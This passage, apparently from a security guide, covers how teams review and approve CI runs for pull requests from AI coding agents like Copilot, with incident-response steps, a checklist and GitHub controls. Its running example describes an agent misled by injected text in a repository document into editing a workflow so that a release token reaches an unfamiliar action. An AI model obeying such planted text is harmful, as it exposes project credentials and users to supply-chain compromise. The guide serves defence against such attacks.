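Re-running a workflow doesn't pick up later fixes. According to GitHub, a re-run uses the original commit and the privileges of whoever first triggered the run, and it is available for 30 days. If someone re-runs a workflow after Copilot has removed a dangerous line, the re-run will use the version that still has it.

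Some projects build their own approval step, such as a `safe-to-test` label that starts a privileged workflow. If the workflow fetches the branch by name, it can run code the reviewer hasn't seen, because someone can push new code after the reviewer adds the label. In the documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool, GitHub recommends fetching a specific commit by its identifier instead.

Other platforms may let an approval last longer. *Security of Pull Requests* describes two approval buttons in Forgejo, a code-hosting system that organisations can run themselves. "Approve once" starts the waiting runs, and a later commit needs another approval. "Approve always" marks the author as trusted until someone revokes that trust or the author goes more than three months without a pull request. That may suit a person with a good record, but it suits a coding agent badly, because each task can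 expose the agent to different text, and reviewers can learn little about that text from the agent's earlier pull requests.

### Content that can change after the review

A commit pins the exact contents of the project's own files, but a CI run also downloads other files. Checksums and full commit identifiers pin some of those downloads. Others, such as container images referenced by tag and scripts fetched from a URL, may change between the review and the run. Whoever controls a URL can also serve one file to a reviewer's browser and another to a CI runner.

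The delay between reading and running makes this worse. A reviewer may read the diff on Friday and approve the run on Monday, and a re-run three weeks later fetches everything again. If a download isn't fixed by a checksum or commit identifier, approving the run means trusting whoever controls the download for as long as anyone can run that commit. That may be reasonable for a well-known operating system image, but it isn't for the setup script in the day-first pull request.

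### After a suspicious run

If the suspicious code has already run, the reviewer should respond without waiting for proof of theft. GitHub's incident guide advises treating a warning as real if nobody can quickly rule it out. The reviewer should immediately contact an administrator or organisation owner, who will be needed for much of the work below. The reviewer should also record times and decisions throughout.

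**1. Stop the run.** `gh run cancel <run-id>` sends the ordinary request. GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference* explains that jobs and steps marked `if: always()` keep going, and an agent's edit to the workflow could have added that condition. If the run continues, a forced cancellation bypasses it:

```text
gh api --method POST repos/<owner>/<repo>/actions/runs/<run-id>/force-cancel
```

GitHub reserves force-cancelling for runs that don't respond to an ordinary cancel request. If new runs keep appearing, an administrator can disable GitHub Actions for the repository. If the job used the organisation's own machine, someone should take that machine off the network but keep its disk for the investigation.

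**2. Preserving the logs.** `gh run view <run-id> --log > run.log` saves the log of a finished run. The team should also save the session log, the original issue and a copy of the branch. GitHub keeps workflow logs for 90 days by default, but someone with the right access can delete a run sooner. If the organisation's audit log includes Git events, they may go back only seven days. This step should take minutes, and if two people are available, one can start on the credentials at the same time.

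A harmful run can leave a clean log, because the log records only what each step printed and can miss network connections, changed files and background processes. GitHub also destroys its hosted runners after each job, so you can't examine the machine later. Projects in the technical preview of GitHub's network firewall for Actions may have a record of outgoing connections, which would be much better evidence than the log.

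**3. Revoking and replacing credentials.** The job token can last up to 24 hours on the organisation's own runners, and other credentials stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them. The list of credentials to revoke and replace should come from the workflow file that ran, because the main branch's version may load fewer secrets. For the day-first pull request, the list includes the tokens for private packages and for releases. The list is longer if the job could request cloud credentials or ran on the organisation's own machine.

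Deleting a secret from GitHub doesn't cancel it, so someone has to revoke it with the service that issued it. The team should save a copy of the branch and then delete the original before storing the new secrets, or another run could steal those too.

Attackers can keep their access if a project does not fully replace its exposed credentials. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports that the attackers behind the Trivy compromise stole a token through an insecure workflow in February. The project did not fully replace its credentials, and the attackers returned in March to move the version tags. GitHub recommends replacing any credential that the attacker might have seen, even without evidence of theft.

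**4. Checking what the run changed.** The repository's activity view lists pushes, force pushes and new branches, with the account behind each. The reviewer should review the entries since the run started, then check tags, releases and pull request approvals. GitHub also suggests searching the audit log for new deploy keys (`public_key.create`), webhooks (`hook.create`) and runners (`repo.register_self_hosted_runner`), any of which could help an attacker get back in. Code search alone isn't enough, because it covers only the default branch.

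The run may also have poisoned a cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a protection for events that people can trigger without write access, but it doesn't cover a `push` workflow on an agent's branch. You can delete all the caches with `gh cache delete --all`, which only makes some builds slower.

A stolen release token may leave no trace on GitHub, so someone also has to compare the versions on the package registry with those the team published. If the registry has an extra version, the team needs to withdraw it and warn users.

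**5. Finding the source text.** In the example, the session log leads to the paragraph in `docs/importing.md`. The team should save a copy of the paragraph, then remove it before any agent, including those on developers' laptops, works on the project again. If the text came from an outside page or package, the team can't delete it, but can stop its agents from reading it and report it to whoever hosts it.

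**6. Review the agent's other pull requests.** The paragraph was there for two weeks, so any agent session in that time may have read it. This lists pull requests from the branches that Copilot creates, including merged and closed ones:

```text
gh pr list --state all --limit 200 --search "head:copilot/"
```

It misses commits that Copilot pushed to other people's branches, and anything from other agents. Merged changes are the most urgent to check, because the project may already be running them. A search for the outside address or the unfamiliar action will find exact copies. Someone still has to read the diffs, because an agent may have carried out the same instruction differently elsewhere.

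### Checklist

**Before reading the diff**

- Has CI already run on this commit?
- Which secrets, permissions and machines can the run reach?
- Who set the task, and what did they ask for?
- Which files should the task change?
- What is the latest commit's identifier?

**In the diff**

- List every changed file, including collapsed ones.
- Read workflow files, local actions, build scripts and test settings.
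- Check new packages' names, addresses, checksums, release dates and install scripts.
- Look for new secrets, wider permissions, different runners and new triggers.
- Look for downloads without a checksum or commit identifier.
- Check infrastructure files and agent instruction files against the task.
- Read the application code and tests for network access, new processes and environment variables.
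- Confirm anything odd independently of the agent.

**Before clicking the button**

- Choose one: approve, remove or split, isolate, refuse.
- Check that the commit identifier hasn't changed.
- Repeat the review after every push.

**If a suspicious run has started**

1. Cancel it, by force if necessary.
2. Save the logs, the issue and the branch.
3. Revoke and replace every credential within reach.
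4. Check branches, tags, releases, caches, packages, keys, webhooks and runners.
5. Find and remove the source text.
6. Review other pull requests from agents that may have read it.

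## Rules and tools that support or replace manual approval

Approving the run after only skimming the day-first workflow file would have given a stranger's action the release token. A project can greatly reduce the damage from such a mistake by configuring GitHub to limit what the agent can change, what a run can access and who can start it. Scanners and AI reviewers can also check the diff before a person does.

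| Control | What it prevents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to edit workflow files | The agent directly changing CI's commands, permissions or secrets | Available for apps and access tokens |
| Required code owners | A merge without review by someone who knows the file | Available |
| Read-only job token | Code in the run using the token to change the repository | Available |
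| Secrets in a protected environment | Jobs on other branches receiving those secrets | Available |
| Workflow execution protections | Unlisted accounts or events starting workflows | Generally available since 17 September 2026 |
| Safer `actions/checkout` | Privileged workflows fetching a fork's code in the usual ways | Available since 18 June 2026 |
| Default block on `pull_request_target` | Outsiders using this trigger in public repositories | Due to start on 2 December 2026 |
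| Lockfile for actions | A moved tag changing what a workflow runs | Generally available since 28 October 2026 |
| Package firewall | Package downloads that break the organisation's rules | Public preview for Enterprise Cloud |

### Keeping agents out of workflow files

On GitHub, changing files in `.github/workflows` requires more than write access to the repository. A GitHub App also needs the `workflows` permission, and a classic personal access token needs the `workflow` scope. If a team connects an agent through an app without that permission, GitHub rejects any push that edits a workflow. With that setup, GitHub would have rejected the day-first branch because it edits a workflow, but the agent could still have pushed a fix to the date parser alone.

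Copilot is harder to restrict. It committed a new workflow in Khan's demonstration, and GitHub's documented limits on the agent cover which branch it can push to, but not which files it can change. In private repositories on paid plans, administrators can add a push rule that rejects changes to chosen file paths. A team should test such a rule by asking Copilot to make a harmless edit to a workflow.

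Several other protections depend on this restriction. An agent that can edit a `pull_request` workflow can make a read-only token writable by changing a single word, as the agent did in the day-first pull request. A read-only default in the repository's settings doesn't prevent this, because the workflow file can set broader permissions.

The restriction doesn't cover a Makefile, a test setting or a local action in `.github/actions`, so an agent can still indirectly change what CI runs. It also blocks legitimate edits, so a person has to make them or give the agent wider permission for that task.

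Code owners can cover the files that the agent is still able to change. A `CODEOWNERS` file for the web application might contain these lines:

```text
/.github/            @example-org/ci-owners
/Dockerfile          @example-org/ci-owners
/package-lock.json   @example-org/ci-owners
/AGENTS.md           @example-org/ci-owners
```

GitHub reads this file from the pull request's target branch, so an agent can't avoid review by removing an owner in the same pull request. If `CODEOWNERS` is stored in `.github`, the first line also protects the file itself. The rule applies to the merge but not to the CI run. Adding the lockfile sends every dependency update to the same few people, who may start approving updates without reading them.

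### Limiting what a run can reach

An environment can keep the release token away from test jobs even if the agent edits their workflow. A job gets an environment's secrets only if it names the environment and its branch meets the environment's rules. If the team had stored `RELEASE_TOKEN` in an environment called `release` that accepts only the main branch, the new line in the day-first workflow would have produced an empty value.

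The agent could have added `environment: release` to the test job, but the job would have failed because GitHub checks the trial merge, which doesn't match a rule for the main branch. This protection works only if nobody has allowed trial merges and the team has deleted any repository-wide copy of the token.

The token for private packages can't go in the same environment, because the tests need it. The team can at least use a token that only allows downloads. Anyone who stole it could then read the company's private packages but not publish a malicious version of one.

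GitHub's March 2026 roadmap describes a plan to tie a secret to a particular workflow, so that "Modified or unexpected workflows won't receive credentials." That would have directly addressed the day-first edit. GitHub aimed for a public preview within three to six months, but its July overview of security changes didn't include the feature. A team can't rely on it until it appears in the repository's settings.

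A firewall can also prevent some thefts of secrets. According to the roadmap, GitHub's firewall for runners works outside the virtual machine, so hostile code can't turn it off even with full control of the runner. In July the technical preview only recorded outgoing traffic, and GitHub described blocking as future work. Blocking unknown addresses would stop code from sending a token straight to an attacker's server, but it wouldn't have stopped the `tj-actions/changed-files` compromise, which printed secrets in the run's log.

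### Controlling who and what can start a workflow

By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows. GitHub's workflow execution protections let administrators separate permission to start workflows from write access. The feature entered public preview on 18 June 2026 and became generally available on 17 September, according to *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026).

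Administrators write two kinds of rule, and GitHub checks both before a run begins. Actor rules list who can start workflows. They can include individual users, everyone with a certain role, GitHub Apps, Copilot and Dependabot. Event rules list the permitted triggers, such as `push` or `pull_request`. If either the account or the event isn't permitted, the workflow doesn't run.

Since September, a rule can also apply to particular workflow files. In Smith's example, a team lets only a named group start `deploy.yml` but lets every contributor start the ordinary tests. The web application's team could restrict its release workflow in the same way. If an agent then added `pull_request` to that workflow's triggers, the agent's push still couldn't start a release.

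If an attacker with repository access edits a workflow to run malicious code, the rules block the run only when they exclude the attacker's account or trigger, although GitHub's June announcement presents the feature as closing this gap. A project that wants Copilot's code tested has to allow Copilot and `pull_request`. The edited `test.yml` uses that combination, so it can still start, and the rules control only whether a workflow starts, not what its commands do. A rule for `release.yml` alone may miss a copy of the workflow under another name, so the release token still needs its own protection.

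Actor rules are more useful for agents whose runs GitHub doesn't hold. Suppose a team uses another company's agent, which pushes through its own app. The team can leave that app off the list, so that its pushes start nothing. If the test workflow also has the `workflow_dispatch` trigger, a permitted person can read the branch and then start the tests manually:

```text
gh workflow run test.yml --ref <branch>
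```

This is a rough substitute for Copilot's approval button. The command tests whatever is on the branch at that moment, so the person should check the latest commit identifier first. It doesn't help with an agent on a laptop that pushes under a developer's name, because GitHub identifies only the developer.

A mistaken rule can stop a project's normal CI. Evaluate mode records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it, although Smith notes that GitHub's documentation lists this mode as an Enterprise Cloud feature. Teams on other plans can try the rule on a less important repository first. GitHub's announcement doesn't explain whether excluding Copilot blocks a run that a person has approved, so they should check that too.

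### Safer defaults for privileged workflows

GitHub has also changed two defaults so that projects get some protection without writing rules. One is the limit on fetching a fork's code with `actions/checkout`. According to GitHub, the action recognises the fork's repository name, standard pull request references, and the identifiers of the fork's latest commit and trial merge.

GitHub had planned to add this protection to older supported versions on 16 July 2026, but an editor's note moved the date. By 30 July, TechRepublic reported that workflows using movable tags had received the protection but version 1 would not.

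GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target` stops workflows that use this trigger from starting. It applies only to public repositories that don't already have a policy on events. Administrators can allow the trigger for chosen workflow files, so a project can, for example, keep a workflow that labels pull requests and block the rest. The policy is in the repository's settings, so an agent can't lift the block by editing a workflow.

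Neither default affects ordinary runs of Copilot's code, which use the `pull_request` trigger on a branch inside the repository. They mainly limit what happens after someone merges a bad workflow that an agent wrote, as in Khan's demonstration.

### Locking the versions of actions

Until recently, a project had to refer to an action by either a readable tag, which the action's owner could move, or a 40-character commit identifier. GitHub (2026) made lockfiles for workflows generally available on 28 October, two weeks after the public preview. The command-line extension `gh actions-lock` creates `.github/workflows/actions.lock`, which records the commit for each action and for any actions it calls. GitHub then runs those commits even if someone moves the tags.

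Projects can add workflows to the lockfile one at a time. Once a workflow is added, GitHub requires an entry for every action the workflow uses. If the day-first agent had added `example-tools/locale-setup@v1` without updating the lockfile, the workflow should have failed instead of running the action. Administrators can also require lockfiles.

If the agent had also run the extension, the lockfile would have recorded the unfamiliar action's current commit, and the job would have run that commit. Locking prevents the action's owner from changing the code later, but it doesn't protect against code that is already malicious. GitHub warns of this and tells people to review actions before locking them.

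Lockfiles also change which edits look suspicious. In *Lock your GitHub Actions* (2026), Hugo van Kemenade shows the extension replacing the commit identifier after `actions/checkout@` with the tag `v7.0.1`. That edit would remove a protection in a project without a lockfile, but here `actions.lock` provides it, so the reviewer should confirm that the new entry exists and compare its commit with the one the tag refers to. An agent can also edit the lockfile, and a changed identifier there can change which code runs without any change to the workflow file.

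In *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応*, the developer songmu (2026) advises referring to actions in the project's own repository with a path that starts with `$/` instead of `./`. GitHub then takes the action from the commit that the workflow came from, not from the files that the job has copied onto the runner, which may be an outsider's in a privileged workflow. But in an ordinary `pull_request` run, that commit includes the agent's changes, so the reviewer still has to read the action.

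Someone also has to keep the locked versions current. Dependabot can update an action and its lockfile entry in the same pull request. songmu strongly recommends it for this, partly because its runs are restricted.

### What dependency scanners see and miss

Before Copilot finishes a pull request, GitHub scans its code with CodeQL, looks for leaked credentials and checks newly added dependencies against the GitHub Advisory Database. The dependency check covers malware advisories and vulnerabilities that the standard severity scale, CVSS, rates high or critical. A package with a known medium-severity flaw can therefore pass. The scans require no extra licence, but administrators can turn them off. The results are in the session log, where the reviewer can confirm that the scans ran.

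A database lookup can't flag a malicious release that nobody has reported. When the compromised axios versions first appeared, a scan would have found a well-known library with no advisory against the new release. A clean result also gets out of date. If the run has been waiting since Friday, scanning the lockfile again on Monday may find an advisory published after Copilot finished.

The day-first pull request would probably pass the lookup even if the database were fully up to date. The database lists packages by name and version, and `example-http` 2.4.2 is a genuine release with nothing wrong with it. The lookup wouldn't detect that the lockfile points to a different file under that name.

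GitHub's dependency review compares a project's dependencies before and after a pull request and shows known vulnerabilities among the changes. Where the feature is available, a reviewer can open this comparison from the list of changed files before any workflow runs. Many projects instead run dependency review as a CI job that fails when it finds a problem. For a Copilot pull request, that job waits for the same approval as the tests, so it can't help the reviewer decide whether to approve the run.

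The package firewall can act later, when the runner tries to download a package. GitHub (2026) put it into public preview for Enterprise Cloud customers on 20 October. It sits between package registries and the machines that use them, including runners and coding agents. Administrators can set a waiting period for new releases, check downloads against the Advisory Database, and look for releases that lack the signed record of origin that earlier ones had. The waiting period is the most valuable of these against an unreported attack, because it doesn't depend on anyone having identified the malware.

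The team has to configure each runner or agent to use the firewall. An edited `.npmrc` or a lockfile entry that points to an outside server might bypass it, so the firewall is more reliable on a network that also blocks direct downloads from everywhere else.

### What workflow linters see and miss

Workflow linters check workflow files for risky settings. GitHub's CodeQL has done this since April 2025, and it detects missing permissions, unvalidated input and places where outside text could become a shell command. GitHub (2025) counted more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in over 158,000 repositories during the preview, or about five per repository. The count shows how common these patterns are, but not how many were exploitable or how many were false alarms.

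A separate open-source linter, zizmor, checks for similar problems. It reads workflow files without executing them, so a reviewer can use it on a local machine while the run is still waiting:

```text
git fetch origin pull/<number>/head
git show FETCH_HEAD:.github/workflows/test.yml > review.yml
zizmor review.yml
```

In the day-first workflow, a linter of this kind should flag the action's movable tag and probably the broad write permission. It can't detect that regional settings don't need a release token, because that depends on the step's purpose. It also can't compare a workflow edit with the issue, and that comparison made every edit in this file suspicious.

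Another reason to run the linter on the reviewer's own machine is that in a `pull_request` workflow, the agent's branch supplies the workflow that calls the linter and possibly the linter's settings. zizmor also accepts comments that turn off a warning for a particular line. A new one may record a reasonable exception, but the reviewer should read the line it applies to.

Linters are most useful for catching flaws that a person would overlook in a familiar-looking line, such as an issue's title inserted into shell code. They are less useful for deciding whether someone manipulated the agent, because ordinary projects contain so many of the same flaws. A long list of old warnings can also hide a new one, so it helps to run the linter on the main branch too and read only the new warnings.

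### AI reviewers

Unlike scanners, AI reviewers can compare a change with a task described in plain language. For example, they could flag a release token as unnecessary for a fix to date parsing. They can also read the diff without executing it, so a team can ask for a review before approving the run. But text in a pull request or repository can mislead these systems too.

Some evidence suggests that automated reviewers catch hidden flaws. The reviewers in the *CyberDual* experiment caught at least 85% of the attacks, but the attacks were exploitable bugs, so the result may not carry over to workflow edits or altered lockfiles. A detection rate alone also isn't enough to judge a reviewer, because one that flagged every pull request would catch every attack.

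Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of injected pull requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If 1 pull request in 10,000 is injected, a million pull requests contain 100 injected ones, and the reviewer catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 legitimate ones, which is about 111 false alarms for every injection it finds. People would still have to investigate the alarms, and they would soon expect each one to be false. The reviewer could help a person decide which diffs to read first, but a team that approved everything it passed would still run CI on 10 of the 100 injected pull requests.

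In September 2026, GitHub added an option that lets its AI reviewer, Copilot, approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready, but this assessment doesn't count toward a required approval by itself. If administrators turn on the option, which is off by default and in public preview, Copilot can submit an approval that does count. A new commit cancels that approval, as it would a person's.

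The option GitHub announced lets Copilot's approval count toward the merge requirement, but it doesn't let Copilot approve a waiting CI run. If Copilot's approval can also count for a pull request that Copilot wrote, the person who assigned the task may no longer need a colleague's approval. GitHub doesn't mention an exception for such pull requests in its announcement, so a team should check whether there is one before turning the option on.

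Administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Documentation and translations are sensible candidates, but workflow files, lockfiles, build scripts, infrastructure and agent instructions are not, because a mistake there can expose credentials or affect later agent sessions. Copilot's code review already checks the coding agent's work before the agent finishes. Another review by the same product may catch an error the first one missed, but it is much less independent than a review by a person who knows the deployment.

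### Should a person approve every run?

People who want to remove manual approval first cite the delay, which is also why GitHub offers a setting that lets CI runs start without approval. Without that setting, GitHub holds the runs after each push. If a reviewer takes an hour to respond and a fix needs three attempts, the pull request waits three hours for approvals, even if each test run takes only four minutes.

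The delay also weakens the agent's work by interrupting the cycle of running code, reading the errors and fixing them. The effect is small for the date parser, whose tests Copilot can run on its own machine during the session, but much larger for a project whose tests need Windows, special hardware or a private service that only CI can reach.

Another objection is that people stop reading and approve out of habit, as Yu and colleagues suspect happens in reviews before a merge. If this also happens with CI runs, the problem is serious, because the run is still delayed but gets the same access it would have had without an approval requirement.

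GitHub's warning about secrets and write access, however, is a reason to keep the hold. The hold also adds less work than it first appears to, because somebody should read the diff before the merge anyway. Reading it before the run mostly moves that work earlier, although later pushes add to it.

#### What the reading costs

Suppose a project gets 1,000 agent pull requests. At Ghaleb's rate of 7.1%, 71 of them would edit CI files. Spending five minutes on each would take 355 minutes, or about six hours.

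The benefit depends on how often injections happen. We still assume that half of injected pull requests edit a workflow and that a stolen release token results in 100 lost hours. We also assume that every injected edit would steal the token if nobody read it, and that a reader would always catch it.

| Assumed share of injected pull requests | Expected loss avoided per 1,000 pull requests | Time spent reading |
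|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours | 6 hours |

In the middle row, the two sides are nearly equal. Reading is clearly worthwhile for a project that attackers are targeting, but hard to justify on these grounds alone for one they ignore. The table leaves out honest agents that copy a dangerous action from a bad example, so it understates the benefit. It also assumes a perfect reader, which overstates the benefit.

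The six hours cover only the review of CI files. If the other 929 pull requests take two minutes each, they add about 31 hours, for a total of 37. A team with this many pull requests has a strong reason to limit what a run can reach, because that reduces the loss from every mistaken approval, including those that don't involve a workflow edit.

#### Running automatically without privileges

A third position is to let CI start automatically but give it nothing worth stealing, as GitHub does with Dependabot. GitHub also restricts runs of code from forks. In its guide to `pull_request_target`, it explains that these restrictions let untrusted workflow code run safely, while the approval requirement is there to prevent abuse of computing time. A careless approval therefore exposes much less when the code comes from a stranger's fork than when it comes from Copilot's branch.

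Running tests automatically with restricted access is the best default where a project can manage it, because the agent gets quick results and safety doesn't depend on someone reviewing each run carefully. GitHub documents two options for Copilot, holding the runs or starting them with ordinary access, so a team has to set up the restricted version itself. The test workflow should load no secrets, use a read-only token and run on GitHub's temporary machines. Valuable secrets should be kept in protected environments, and the agent must not be able to edit workflow files.

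That last condition is the hard one to meet for Copilot in a public repository. If the team can't block workflow edits, an agent could give its own run a writable token, so the hold should stay on. GitHub doesn't hold runs from another company's agent, but that agent may still be easier to run this way because the team can connect it through an app without the `workflows` permission.

Some tests will fail without credentials. For example, the web application can't install its private packages without `NPM_TOKEN`. The team could build a container image from the main branch with those packages already installed, and let the agent's tests use it. This would protect the token, but the tests would still have access to the private packages' code.

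Tests that need a credential can go in a separate job with its own environment. On plans that support it, an environment can require a named person's approval before the job starts. The date parser's tests would then run after every push without manual approval, while a test that logs in to the payment service would wait until someone had read the diff. Reviewers would get fewer requests, each for a run that could expose a credential.
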